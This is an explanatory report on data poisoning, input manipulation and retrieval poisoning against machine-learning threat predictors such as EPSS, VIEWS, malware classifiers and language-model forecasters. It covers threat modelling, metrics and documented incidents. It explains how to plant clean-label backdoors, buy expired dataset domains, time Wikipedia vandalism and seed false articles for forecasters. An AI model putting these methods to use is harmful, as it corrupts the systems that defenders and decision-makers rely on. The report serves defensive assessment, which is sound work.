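# Data poisoning and other attacks on machine-learning systems that predict security threats

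## Security prediction systems and how their accuracy is measured

A security prediction system is a model that detects, classifies or forecasts threats, from an intrusion on an office network to the outbreak of a war. Companies and governments use such systems because there are too many emails, files, connections, software flaws and news reports for any staff to review. The systems discussed here use machine learning. Developers collect past cases, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit those cases, so nobody writes the rules by hand. The model then makes predictions about new cases.

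A model learns from past cases, so an adversary who can alter those cases can alter its judgements. Data poisoning means deliberately altering or adding training data to change what a model learns. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, date the first such attacks to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. An adversary can also leave the training data unchanged and alter the inputs to the trained model.

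Some of these systems detect threats and others predict them. In *Event Prediction in the Big Data Era*, Zhao (2020) defines detection as concerning events that have happened or are under way, and prediction as concerning events still to come. An analyst can open a file that a detector passed as harmless and find out today whether the detector was wrong, but can't check a forecast for next month until then.

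### From spam filters to news-reading forecasters

A spam filter is trained on messages that people have already sorted into junk and legitimate mail, and each click of a "report spam" button can add an example. A malware classifier is trained the same way on files. To build one for Android phones, developers collect apps that analysts have judged malicious or harmless, reduce each app to a list of features (such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls), and train a model to tell the two groups apart. The judgement attached to each example is called its label.

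Developers often train network anomaly detectors without labels, because nobody has marked the malicious connections in past traffic. They fit a model to ordinary traffic as a baseline, and the detector raises an alarm when traffic departs from it, such as when an office printer sends several gigabytes abroad at three in the morning. If an intruder was already active during training, the intruder's traffic becomes part of the baseline.

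Exploit prediction deals with software flaws, which are far too numerous for anyone to fix them all. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) report in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* that MITRE, which keeps the public list of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVEs), published 25,068 new ones in 2022, while the median company in one survey fixed only 15.5% of its open flaws in a month. Their Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that sensors will record an attempt to exploit a given flaw within 30 days. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, publishes the scores free every day, though a company generates them, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS Models*. Version 5, with a release date of June 2026, covers more than 318,000 CVEs, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*.

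Conflict early warning works on a longer timescale. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) forecasts monthly deaths from armed conflict in each country and, for Africa and the Middle East, in each cell of a grid of squares about 55 km wide near the equator. The outcome data come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, whose staff code reported deaths. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) note in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that governments and international organisations already include such forecasts in the dashboards they use to make decisions.

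The newest kind of prediction system is a language model that searches the news and gives a probability. In the AIA Forecaster, built by Bridgewater AIA Labs, several software agents research the same question separately, each choosing its next query based on what it has already found. A supervising agent looks for disagreements among them, runs further searches to resolve these, and produces a single probability. A statistical correction then moves that probability away from 0.5, because language models tend to hedge. The developers claim in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) that the system matches superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) on ForecastBench, a public test. On a harder set of 1,610 questions from prediction markets, they found it slightly less accurate than the market price. The design is not specific to finance, so the system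 would handle a question about a border clash in the same way.

### One system from collection to retraining

EPSS is the best of these systems to examine in full, because its developers have described most of how it works. For every vulnerability and every day, Jacobs and colleagues record whether anyone observed an attempt to exploit it. The observations come from Fortinet, AlienVault, the Shadowserver Foundation and GreyNoise, which have worldwide networks of intrusion detectors and honeypots (decoy machines meant to attract attacks). Between July 2016 and December 2022, these networks produced 6.4 million observations, covering 12,243 of 192,035 published vulnerabilities, or 6.4%.

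A "yes" in this record means only that someone attempted an attack, whether or not it succeeded. Jacobs and colleagues could not distinguish criminals' attempts from researchers' tests. The prediction system's labels also come largely from other security prediction systems. Most of the sensors detect attacks by signature, so an attack gets no label if nobody has written a signature for it.

Version 3 of EPSS uses 1,477 features. They include the software's vendor, phrases from the description of the flaw, the number of references in the CVE entry, whether exploit code appears on GitHub and two other sites, whether the flaw is in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, and the number of mentions on Twitter. Jacobs and colleagues did not try to validate the tweets or filter out bots. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, version 4 added several hundred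 websites and feeds that discuss vulnerabilities.

Training links features to labels. The algorithm builds decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The final version 3 model used data from November 2021 to October 2022. To test it, the developers gave it the state of every flaw on 1 December 2022 and compared its predicted probabilities with what the sensors recorded up to 30 December. If they had instead tested it on a random sample of all the records, the model could have learnt the outcomes for one December from records made the following January.

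After that, the model stays fixed while its inputs change. FIRST's *The EPSS Model* describes how the operators update the information about each flaw every day and run the trained model on it again. A score can jump overnight because somebody has published exploit code.

The developers retrain the model much less often. They began publishing version 2 scores in March 2022, version 3 in March 2023, version 4 in 2025 and version 5 in 2026. According to Empirical Security, the accuracy of version 3 slipped slightly before version 4 replaced it. This is drift, a change in the data over time that lowers accuracy without any attack. Outsiders have limited means of checking these claims. The general method is public, but *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST does not share the underlying data, the model or the source code.

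### Where false data gets in

Suppose someone uploads a repository to GitHub and falsely claims that it contains working exploit code for a flaw that nobody can exploit. After the next daily refresh, the score for that one flaw may rise, even though the model has not changed. This is input manipulation, which means altering the data a trained model uses to make a prediction. Deleting the repository corrects the score at the next refresh. Jacobs and colleagues raise the possibility of manipulation through GitHub and Twitter, but had no evidence of it in practice.

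If the repository is still there when the developers assemble a year of data for the next version, it becomes a training example of a flaw with exploit code and no exploitation. One such example among so many would have almost no effect, but data poisoning with a large number of them could make the model give exploit code too little weight, which would also affect its predictions for flaws the attacker never touched. Deleting the repositories afterwards does not undo this, because the model's trees have already been built, and the error lasts until somebody trains a new model on clean data. In version 3, a false sensor report can only poison the model, because sensor reports are used as labels and not as features.

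The same false item can be data poisoning or input manipulation, depending on whether the system takes it in during training or after deployment. Vassilev and colleagues also classify attacks by these two stages. They use "evasion" for deployment-stage changes that alter a prediction, but it is clearer to keep that word for input manipulation meant to escape detection, such as rearranging a malicious program until a classifier labels it harmless. An attacker who manipulates inputs to raise a conflict forecast is not evading anything.

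Language-model forecasters have an entrance of their own. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, set out the usual steps. The system turns the question into search queries and retrieves the articles that match best and that appeared before the forecast date. It rates each article for relevance, keeps the best ones and summarises them. Then it generates several forecasts from the summaries and takes the median. Retrieval poisoning means planting false documents where such a search will find them. The attacker need not touch the model, its training data or the question. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, study an attacker who knows nothing except the question and whose only act is to publish articles. (Stadie also helped to build the AIA Forecaster.)

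Retrieval poisoning resembles input manipulation in that neither changes the model itself. However, an attacker can submit a malicious file directly to a classifier, whereas a planted article can affect a forecast only if the search selects it from among thousands of genuine ones. An assessor therefore has to measure both how often the search returns the false article and how often the forecast changes as a result. Retraining on clean files can fix a poisoned malware classifier, but retraining a language model leaves the false article in the archive, where the search will still find it.

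### Counting alarms

Assessing the harm these attacks do requires a measure of how well the system predicts threats. The most familiar measure is accuracy, the share of all cases that the system judges correctly, but it is close to useless in security. Nearly all cases are harmless, so a system can have very high accuracy even if it misses most of the threats.

Suppose a detector examines 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious. The base rate, the share of all events that are real threats, is 0.01%. If the detector's recall, the share of real threats that it flags, is 90%, it catches 90 of the 100 and misses 10. Even if its false-positive rate, the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags, is only 0.1%, the 999,900 harmless events produce about 1,000 false alarms. Of the day's roughly 1,090 alarms, 90 are real threats, so the detector's precision, the share of flags that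 are real threats, is about 8.3%.

The table shows the same detector after two different kinds of damage from poisoning, and beside it a detector that never raises an alarm.

| Detector | Threats caught | Threats missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 90 | 10 | about 1,000 | 90% | 8.3% | 99.90% |
| False-positive rate raised to 0.5% | 90 | 10 | about 5,000 | 90% | 1.8% | 99.50% |
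| Recall halved | 45 | 55 | about 1,000 | 45% | 4.3% | 99.89% |
| No alarms at all | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 99.99% |

Of the four detectors, the one that does nothing has the highest accuracy. When the false-positive rate rises to 0.5%, the analyst has about 5,090 alarms to read instead of 1,090, probably cannot read them all, and starts to ignore them, yet accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point. When recall halves, 55 of 100 intruders get through instead of 10, but accuracy falls by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, too little to notice on a chart.

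A formula shows why the base rate has such force. Write r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and b for the base rate. Then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

With b at 0.0001, even a very small f far exceeds the product rb. For half of its alarms to be real, this detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, about one-eleventh of its current rate. Advertised precision figures can also be misleading. If a vendor tests the same detector on a collection of files that is half malicious, b is 0.5 and precision is 99.9%. Precision changes with the proportion of malicious files, while recall and the false-positive rate stay the same as long as the threats themselves are of the same sort.

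According to FIRST, 139,473 CVEs had a current severity score on 1 October 2023, and sensors recorded exploitation attempts against 3,852 of them over the next 30 days. The common policy of fixing every flaw with a severity of 7 or more out of 10 flagged 80,024 flaws, including 3,166 of the exploited ones, for a recall of 82.2% and a precision of just under 4%. Flagging every flaw with an EPSS probability of 0.1 or more selected 3,735, of which 2,435 were exploited, for a recall of 63.2% and a precision of 65.2%. (EPSS documents call recall "coverage" and precision "efficiency".) Plain accuracy barely reflects how useful EPSS is, since the EPSS policy gets 98.1% of cases right and a policy of fixing nothing gets 97.2%.

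FIRST leaves the choice of threshold to its users. A threshold of 0.5 gives a precision of around 85% and a recall of around 45%. In the December 2022 test by Jacobs and colleagues, version 3 of EPSS with a threshold of 0.36 had a precision of 78.5% and a recall of 67.8%. Strictly following the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities did worse on both measures, with a precision of 53.2% and a recall of 5.9%. To compare models without choosing a threshold, developers plot precision against recall at every threshold and take the area under the curve. Version 3 scored 0.779 on this measure and version 2 scored 0.429 on the same data. Empirical Security gives scores of 0.633 for version 5 and 0.514 for version 4, on a measure that it describes only as rewarding the right ranking. The lower score for version 5 does not mean that it is worse than version 3, because the developers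 changed the sources of their labels between the two versions and such scores are comparable only on the same data.

All of these figures depend on accurate labels. In EPSS, the same sensor networks supply both the training examples and the outcomes used for testing. A long run of false sensor reports would therefore corrupt both the training and test data, and a poisoned model's measured precision might still look normal.

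### Scoring probabilities

EPSS, VIEWS and the language models give probabilities, which are harder to score than yes-or-no predictions. If a forecaster gives a coup a probability of 0.3 and the coup happens, that single case does not show whether the forecast was wrong. Researchers can check calibration over many cases. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about 30% of the events it gave a probability of 0.3 should have happened.

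The Brier score measures the error of each forecast as the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's score is the mean over all forecasts, and lower is better. Squaring the gap penalizes confident errors heavily. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 0.1 scores (0.1 − 0)², which is 0.01. If false data pushes that forecast up to 0.7, it scores 0.49, forty-nine times as much.

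A Brier score means little without a baseline. Jacobs and colleagues report a score of 0.0162 for version 3 of EPSS and call this very low. But sensors recorded attempts against only about 4% of flaws that month, so assigning a probability of 0.04 to every flaw on the list would have scored about 0.04. EPSS removes about three-fifths of that error, which is a solid gain but a smaller one than 0.0162 on a scale from 0 to 1 suggests. Giving every flaw the same probability would also have been perfectly calibrated, but it would not have helped anyone decide what to fix first. A good Brier score therefore requires forecasts that are well calibrated and also separate the likely cases from the unlikely ones.

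A forecaster can get better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones while its probabilities become less accurate. Lu and Zhang tested forecasters built on small open language models on 500 questions, 15% of which resolved to yes. Adding the news search slightly improved one model's ranking but worsened its Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250, because the model now gave nearly every event far too high a probability. Answering 0.15 to every question would have scored 0.127, and the market prices scored 0.074. None of the forecasters beat the constant answer, even before they were attacked. Lu and Zhang therefore measured the effects of attacks on weak forecasters, and their results may not apply to a system like Bridgewater's.

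In conflict forecasting, a model that always predicts no deaths or no change can be hard to beat. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) reports that Hegre and colleagues counted zero deaths in 87% of country-months and 99% of grid-cell months, and that the VIEWS team therefore supplies a benchmark that always predicts zero. In an earlier VIEWS competition on predicting changes in the number of deaths, most entries did worse on common measures than a model that always predicted no change. Models can also predict too much violence. According to *The geometry of conflict* (2026), VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 grid cells along the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, but only 7 cells reached that level, so its precision there was at most 37%. That paper promotes a rival model, and the example covers only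 one border over six months.

Conflict forecasts also predict numbers of deaths, and an average can hide the small risk of a massacre that an early-warning office is looking for. A district with a 1% chance of 120 deaths in a month and a district where one or two people die every month can both have a mean of 1.2. Hegre and colleagues therefore asked the teams in their challenge to submit a whole distribution, as up to 1,000 sampled outcomes for each place and month, so that such risks would show.

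Averaging over many forecasts also makes an attack harder to detect. Suppose an agency scores 500 forecasts a year and an adversary changes only one, from 0.1 to 0.7. If the forecast event does not happen, the agency's mean Brier score worsens by 0.48 divided by 500, or about 0.001. If the event does happen, the tampering improves the mean, because the altered forecast scores 0.09 and the original 0.1 would have scored 0.81.

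## Working out who can tamper with the data

An agency that scores 500 forecasts a year will not notice one altered forecast in its Brier score, so it needs to work out in advance who could alter one. Security engineers do this with a threat model, a written account of who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can change. For a system that learns from data, most of the work is tracing where the data come from. An assessor can do this in five steps.

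1. List every source that the system learns from or reads, including labels, bought feeds and any model file that somebody else made.
2. For each source, write down who can add to it or change it.
3. Find out who decides the labels.
4. Find out how long a change takes to reach the model or its output, and whether anyone looks at it on the way.
5. Ask what an attacker would gain by changing it.

The third step is easy to skip, because labels often come from outside the organisation that trains the model. Antivirus engines label much of the world's malware. The death counts behind VIEWS come from published reports, so someone who planted a convincing false report of a massacre might change the outcome the model learns to predict.

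The delay before false data takes effect can differ within one system. The false GitHub repository affects an EPSS score overnight but the EPSS model only at the next retraining. Some detectors learn much faster. Vassilev and colleagues describe industrial-plant detectors that operators often retrain on data from the running plant, because its normal signals shift over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining, so the detector later treats a real attack as normal.

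The answer to the fifth step depends on the adversary. A ransomware gang wants its file to pass as harmless. A government preparing a border raid wants a low forecast for one district in one month. Some attackers want a false alarm. For example, a software developer might want a malware detector to block a competitor's app.

### What the attacker wants

In NIST's March 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive systems by three broad aims: disrupting availability, violating integrity and compromising privacy.

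An availability attack is meant to lower a model's accuracy across the board. The spam-filter attack of 2008 was one. The researchers who designed it filled spam messages with long runs of words that appear in legitimate mail. A filter trained on those messages treated the words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate mail as well. Operators can usually detect this sort of attack by watching precision and recall, because both the damage and the drop in the figures are large. (Vassilev and colleagues also count attacks that merely slow a system down as availability attacks. The term has the narrower meaning here.)

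Integrity attacks are harder to detect. A targeted attack is meant to cause errors on chosen cases while the rest stay correct, so overall performance figures barely change. A backdoor is a learned response that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs, since the attacker has to put the trigger in both. A backdoor gives the attacker more flexibility, because they can decide after training which malicious files should carry the trigger, while a targeted attack requires them to choose the case beforehand.

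Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or copy the model. They matter here mainly as preparation for other attacks, because an attacker with a good copy of a detector can test them on it in private.

### What the attacker knows and can change

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to submit inputs and see the predictions. A grey-box attacker knows part of it, such as the type of model but not its parameters, or the features but not the training examples. White-box tests show how bad the worst case is, and black-box attacks are the most practical to carry out.

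The taxonomy treats capability separately. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs at prediction time, and may be able to query the model. A sixth entry, "label limit", is a restriction under which attackers can add training examples but cannot choose their labels. For language models, Vassilev and colleagues add control of resources, the documents and web pages that a model reads while it works. Retrieval poisoning depends on this capability.

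The term "grey box" is too broad to be useful on its own. Commercial malware detectors often combine a publicly known design with private data and a mix of known and secret features, so two grey-box attackers may have almost nothing in common. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean et al., 2018) therefore describes an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials give the framework its name.

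- Features: which of the model's features can the attacker read, and does he know their exact values?
- Algorithm: does he know the learning algorithm and the model's parameters?
- Instances: how much of the training set does he have, and is it enough to train a good copy?
- Leverage: which features can he alter, and what else changes when he does?

Each example is a list of features x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The attacker can read one subset of these features, R, and alter another, W. He trains a substitute model with his own algorithm A′ on his own examples S′, prepares false data that work against the substitute, and hopes they also work against the real model. Gaps in R, A′ or S′ make the substitute a less reliable test of the false data. A small W limits what his false examples can look like, so he may need more of them.

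Leverage is often the most informative of the four. Suciu and colleagues rebuilt a system that predicted from Twitter and public databases which software flaws would be exploited. It used 72 features, including each flaw's severity score and the words in tweets about it. Their imagined attacker has an exploit for one flaw and wants the system to give no warning about it. He cannot add flaws to the training set, because these come from official databases, and he cannot change their severity scores, but he can tweet about similar flaws that nobody has exploited. He uses the words that normally appear in tweets about his own flaw, and the model gradually learns to associate those words with flaws that are never exploited. The labels stay correct, since they depend on whether an exploit exists. Each simulated attack was limited to 20 flaws. Version 3 of EPSS also counted Twitter mentions, but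 these were one feature among 1,477, so the same attacker would have had much less leverage over it.

The framework also helps a defender decide what to keep secret. In one test, Suciu and colleagues hid 32% of the pixels from an attacker who was trying to evade a classifier of handwritten digits. The attack succeeded 67% of the time against the attacker's own substitute classifier but only 3% of the time against the real one. An attacker with full knowledge succeeded 80% of the time. Hiding features worked well in this test, but it covered only one method of evading an image classifier, and the result may not carry over to poisoning.

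### Files that anyone can submit

A malware author usually can't mislabel training examples, though much research on poisoning assumes that attackers can. He may still be able to carry out clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker controls training examples but not their labels. The way security companies collect files makes this a realistic threat.

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how outsiders' files can enter a malware classifier's training data. A company needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files to train a good classifier. Harmless software is particularly hard to cover because it includes so many versions and so many programs written for a single customer. Companies therefore obtain files from threat-intelligence platforms, to which anyone can submit. The platform runs each file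 through a set of antivirus engines, and their verdicts become the label. The company may add a small collection of files that its own staff have checked before training its model. Few companies have the specialists and tools to screen so many incoming files properly.

The attacker submits harmless programs that share an unusual combination of feature values. The engines correctly label them harmless, and the classifier learns to associate the combination with harmless software. Later the attacker builds the same combination into malware. Because the labels are correct, checking them would not expose the attack. Severi and colleagues consider it much less likely that an outsider would control the whole training process, because security companies are cautious and prefer to train their own models or at least control the training software. A lot of earlier work on backdoors had assumed that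 the attacker had such control.

Suciu and colleagues tested whether the engines would label such files as harmless, using a targeted attack on an Android malware classifier. They took apps that an older dataset listed as harmless, added ten features from a malicious app to each, and submitted 19,632 of the results to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines. They counted an app as malicious if at least two engines flagged it, the rule used for the original dataset. VirusTotal returned a malicious label in 7,785 cases, probably because the engines had begun to detect the underlying app since the dataset was made. Of the other 11,847 apps, 10,536 (89%) kept their harmless label.

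The experiment shows that an attacker can usually get the label he wants without access to the labelling, but not that a vendor would have chosen the attacker's files for training. An assessor of a particular product should ask the vendor how it selects files from the platforms, how many it accepts from one submitter and how soon it trains on them.

### Expired domains and timed edits

Attackers have two other ways to tamper with the enormous datasets used to train image and language models. Developers often cannot distribute such a dataset as a single file because of its size, privacy or copyright, so they publish a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and each user downloads the content separately. If the owner of a listed domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy the name and put different content at the old addresses. This is called split-view poisoning because the people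 who download the content get something different from what the people who compiled the list saw.

Effective poisoning costs roughly $1,000 for many datasets and as little as $60 for some, according to *AI Data Security*, guidance that the US National Security Agency issued in May 2025 with other American agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Both figures come from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), for which Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues looked up which domains in ten datasets had expired and what a registrar would charge for them. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which list about 400 million and 750 million images respectively. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.1% of COYO-700M.

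Even 0.01% of LAION-400M is about 40,000 images. Carlini and colleagues replaced only 1,000 images in a private copy of the dataset. They chose images whose existing captions suited the attack and whose domains would have cost $1,000 in total. The model they trained on this copy misclassified the chosen target image as intended in 60% of cases. The attacker could not have changed the captions, so this too was poisoning without control of the labels.

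Older datasets are easier targets because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000. To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought some of the domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned, but found no sign that anyone had already used the method. The prices date from 2023. Six of the datasets now come with hashes, which let users check that an image has not changed.

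The second route, frontrunning, requires control of a page for only a few minutes. Many training sets include Wikipedia text, which developers take from official snapshots rather than the live site. English Wikipedia begins a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month and works through the articles in a predictable order. An editor who vandalises a page just before its turn can get false text into the snapshot. The text stays there for everyone who trains on that snapshot, even if a volunteer soon corrects the live page.

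Carlini and colleagues estimated, without making any edits, that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. They combined their error in predicting when each article would be copied with the time volunteers had taken to reverse past edits. About a third of those edits had stood for more than an hour. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The joint guidance repeats the 6.5% as the share that attackers "would be able to successfully poison", which is a stronger claim than the original. Carlini and colleagues expected Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive addresses to keep any real attacker well below that figure. But an attacker interested in one border dispute needs to poison only a few articles, and can try again at the next snapshot.

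Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning is difficult to mount in the real world, because the attacker needs control over training. The NSA and its partners call split-view poisoning and frontrunning "reasonably straightforward". Both can be right, because the difficulty depends on the source of the data. Carlini and colleagues' cost estimates can't be applied to a threat feed, because none of the datasets they cover contains malware or network traffic. The estimates matter most for forecasters built on language models, which learn from web data on this scale. An agency that never downloads such a dataset can still be affected by false data in it if the agency uses a model that somebody else trained on it. Any system that reads a fixed list of websites, as EPSS has done since version 4, could have the same weakness on a smaller scale if one of the sites lets its domain lapse.

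### Breaking in

All the routes so far use access that the public already has. An attacker can also steal access, or already have it as an employee. An assessor has to include attacks on the computers that run a model, because a false record does the same harm whether it arrives through a public form or a stolen password. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to older cybersecurity taxonomies, which is reasonable for researchers classifying what is new about machine learning.

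Stored training data are an obvious target. The NSA and its partners advise organisations to protect data against insiders and intruders from the moment they collect them, and to make sure nobody can alter them once they are in the system. Access to the labelling tool may be even more useful to an attacker. Someone who can change labels can use label flipping, which means giving training examples the wrong label, instead of carefully constructing a clean-label attack. Vassilev and colleagues note that mislabelling a few examples that resemble the target may be enough.

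A data supplier can be easier to break into than its customers. Suciu and colleagues rebuilt a system that predicted which organisations would suffer a data breach, using data that included blacklists of internet addresses that had sent spam or attacks. An attacker who compromised one blacklist could alter the records of many organisations at once. He could also break into a few organisations and misuse their servers until the blacklists correctly listed them. In both cases he aims to teach the model that a bad record does not lead to a breach, so that it gives no warning about the organisation he plans to attack next.

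Model files and software need the same scrutiny as data. Developers often start from a model that another company has trained and adjust it with their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in the original model survived fine-tuning. They also describe an attack in which a supplier uses the training software to tamper with the random choices made during training, so that the model does worse on selected classes. Inspecting the training data would not reveal this attack, because the data are clean.

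An insider with administrator rights has white-box knowledge and most of the capabilities in the taxonomy, so an assessor should not dismiss white-box results as unrealistic. They show roughly what a disloyal employee, or an intruder using that employee's account, could do.

### A threat model for one agency

Suppose a customs agency runs a detector that classifies each connection on its network as malicious or harmless. The agency started with a vendor's model and retrains it on the first of every month. The table shows how the five steps apply to this detector.

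| Source | Who can write to it | Delay before it has an effect | Likely aim | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live connections | Anyone who can reach the network | None | Evasion | High |
| Past traffic that raised no alarm, which the agency labels harmless | Anyone who can reach the network, including an intruder already inside | Up to a month | Targeted attack, to make one intruder's traffic look ordinary | High |
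| Analysts' verdicts on past alarms, which serve as labels | Eleven analysts, and anyone who steals one of their passwords | Up to a month | Targeted attack by label flipping | Medium |
| Stored training data and training code | Four administrators, one contractor, and anyone who steals their passwords | Up to a month | Any | Medium |
| Recordings of malicious and harmless traffic from a sharing platform | Anyone, though antivirus engines decide the labels | One to four months | Backdoor | Medium |
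| The vendor's starting model | The vendor's staff, and anyone who breaks into the vendor | Until the agency installs the next release, twice a year | Backdoor | Medium |
| A bought list of hostile addresses | The supplier, and anyone who can get an address reported | A few hours | Availability attack, to bury analysts in false alarms | Low |
| A language model that summarises alarms, trained by its maker on web pages | Anyone who can buy an expired domain or edit Wikipedia | A year or more | Misleading summaries | Low |

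The priorities are judgements based on how many people can write to a source, whether anyone examines the data before they take effect, and how much harm an attack would do before somebody noticed. Outsiders can influence the address list, but it gets a low priority because a flood of false alarms would be visible within hours and the agency can switch the list off. If the detector blocked connections automatically, the same flood could cut customs officers off from their own systems, and the list would move to the top of the table. The language model ranks low because it only describes alarms and doesn't determine whether they are raised.

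The second row ranks high because nobody checks traffic that raised no alarm, and there is far too much of it to do so. Recent work on a similar system suggests that the amount of false data required may also be small. *WAPP* (2026) tests a web firewall that learns from live requests what each field of a form should accept. For one username field, it rates the learned rules as degraded when 0.2% of the training requests were malicious and as broken at 0.5%, or about two and five malicious requests alongside 990 harmless ones. The paper assumes that these requests had already got past the firewall's other rules, and it uses practice applications instead of production traffic, so the agency should not assume that the same percentages apply to its own system. The agency could also add two details from the paper's threat model to each row, namely whether the false data would come from one source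 or many and whether they would arrive in a burst or slowly, since a slow stream from many addresses is the hardest to pick out.

The agency also has to consider the rows together, because a backdoor needs both false examples in training and the trigger in later inputs. An outsider can supply both without breaking into anything, by uploading recordings to the sharing platform and then sending connections to the network. The platform is rated medium priority because the agency takes only a small sample of recordings from it. If the agency began to import them in bulk, the rating should rise to high.

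## Attacks recorded outside the laboratory

The priorities in the customs agency's table are based on what an attacker could do. To judge how likely an attack is, an assessor also needs to know what attackers have done, and the public record is thin. A good place to start is MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that MITRE still updates. MITRE labels each case as either an incident or an exercise, and exercises are usually staged by researchers. Of the first 61 cases, 18 are incidents and 43 are exercises.

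Only two of those 18 incidents involve poisoned training data. One concerns VirusTotal, and the other concerns Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, so a group of users sent it abusive messages until it produced abuse too. Microsoft took it down within 24 hours. Tay did not predict threats, so the VirusTotal incident is the only one of the 18 that involves poisoning a security prediction system.

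Other sources report several more cases, which vary widely in whether they establish only an attempted attack, an effect on the model, or harm to someone.

### False reports and doctored files

The clearest first-hand account of poisoning comes from Google. When Gmail puts a message in the junk folder by mistake, any user can report it as "not spam", and the filter learns from such reports. Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of their own spam messages as legitimate, a form of poisoning called label flipping. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

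Bursztein led Google's anti-abuse research team, so there is little reason to doubt that the attempts took place. He did not say whether any of them changed what Gmail's filter let through. Vassilev and colleagues report instead that attackers sent millions of emails to poison the filter at about the time of the Tay affair, and their wording suggests that other malicious mail then got past it. The two accounts may describe different attacks, but Bursztein was writing about his own employer's filter, and his account supports citing Gmail as a case of repeated attempts, not of proven harm.

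In the VirusTotal case, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware (malware that locks files until the victim pays). According to MITRE, which dates the case to 2020, someone had submitted many samples of the family to a virus-sharing platform in a short time. The samples had the same compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers concluded that somebody had used a program to generate variants of one original file. Some of the variants would not run but still received the family's label.

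An earlier text of the entry, *added VirusTotal case-study*, also credits Christiaan Beek of McAfee with the report and says that several vendors classified the files as the ransomware even though most of them would not run. It says the variants poisoned the dataset used to recognise the family. MITRE cites no public report for any of this, so outsiders cannot check which vendors' models changed or by how much. Nobody has identified the attacker or the motive, and no account shows that a model later missed real ransomware or blocked a useful program. The case also appears in the NIST taxonomy and in AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, but AVID's text is the same as MITRE's, and all three sources rest on a single report.

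The harm is much better documented in a dispute that became public in 2015, when Reuters reported that Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow antivirus company, had for more than ten years tricked rivals' products into treating harmless files as malicious. The story, which iTnews carried as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, relied on two anonymous former employees. They said company researchers inserted malicious code into important software found on many PCs and sent the result anonymously to VirusTotal. Rivals' engines flagged the doctored file, and if it looked enough like the original, they flagged the original too. This was in effect clean-label poisoning, because the doctored file did contain malicious code and the rivals labelled it themselves. The former employees named Microsoft, AVG and Avast as targets and said that the co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks.

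The company denied ever running such a campaign. In a reply quoted in bit-tech's *Eugene Kaspersky denies sabotaging rivals' software*, Eugene Kaspersky called the accusations "complete nonsense" and complained that Reuters had published them without evidence. The company also said it had been a victim itself in November 2012, when an unknown third party led it to misclassify files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the Steam gaming platform.

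It is unclear who carried out attacks of this kind, but antivirus makers have described them on the record. In March 2013 customers called Microsoft to complain that its antivirus program had quarantined printer software. Dennis Batchelder, who directed the company's anti-malware research, took about six hours to work out why. Someone had put malicious code into a copy of a legitimate printer file, and after Microsoft classified the copy as malicious, its program also flagged the genuine file because the two were so similar. Over the following months his team found hundreds and then thousands of good files altered in the same way. AVG's former chief technology officer said that his company had received waves of such samples, usually four a year, for about four years. Avast staff found doctored network drivers in several language versions.

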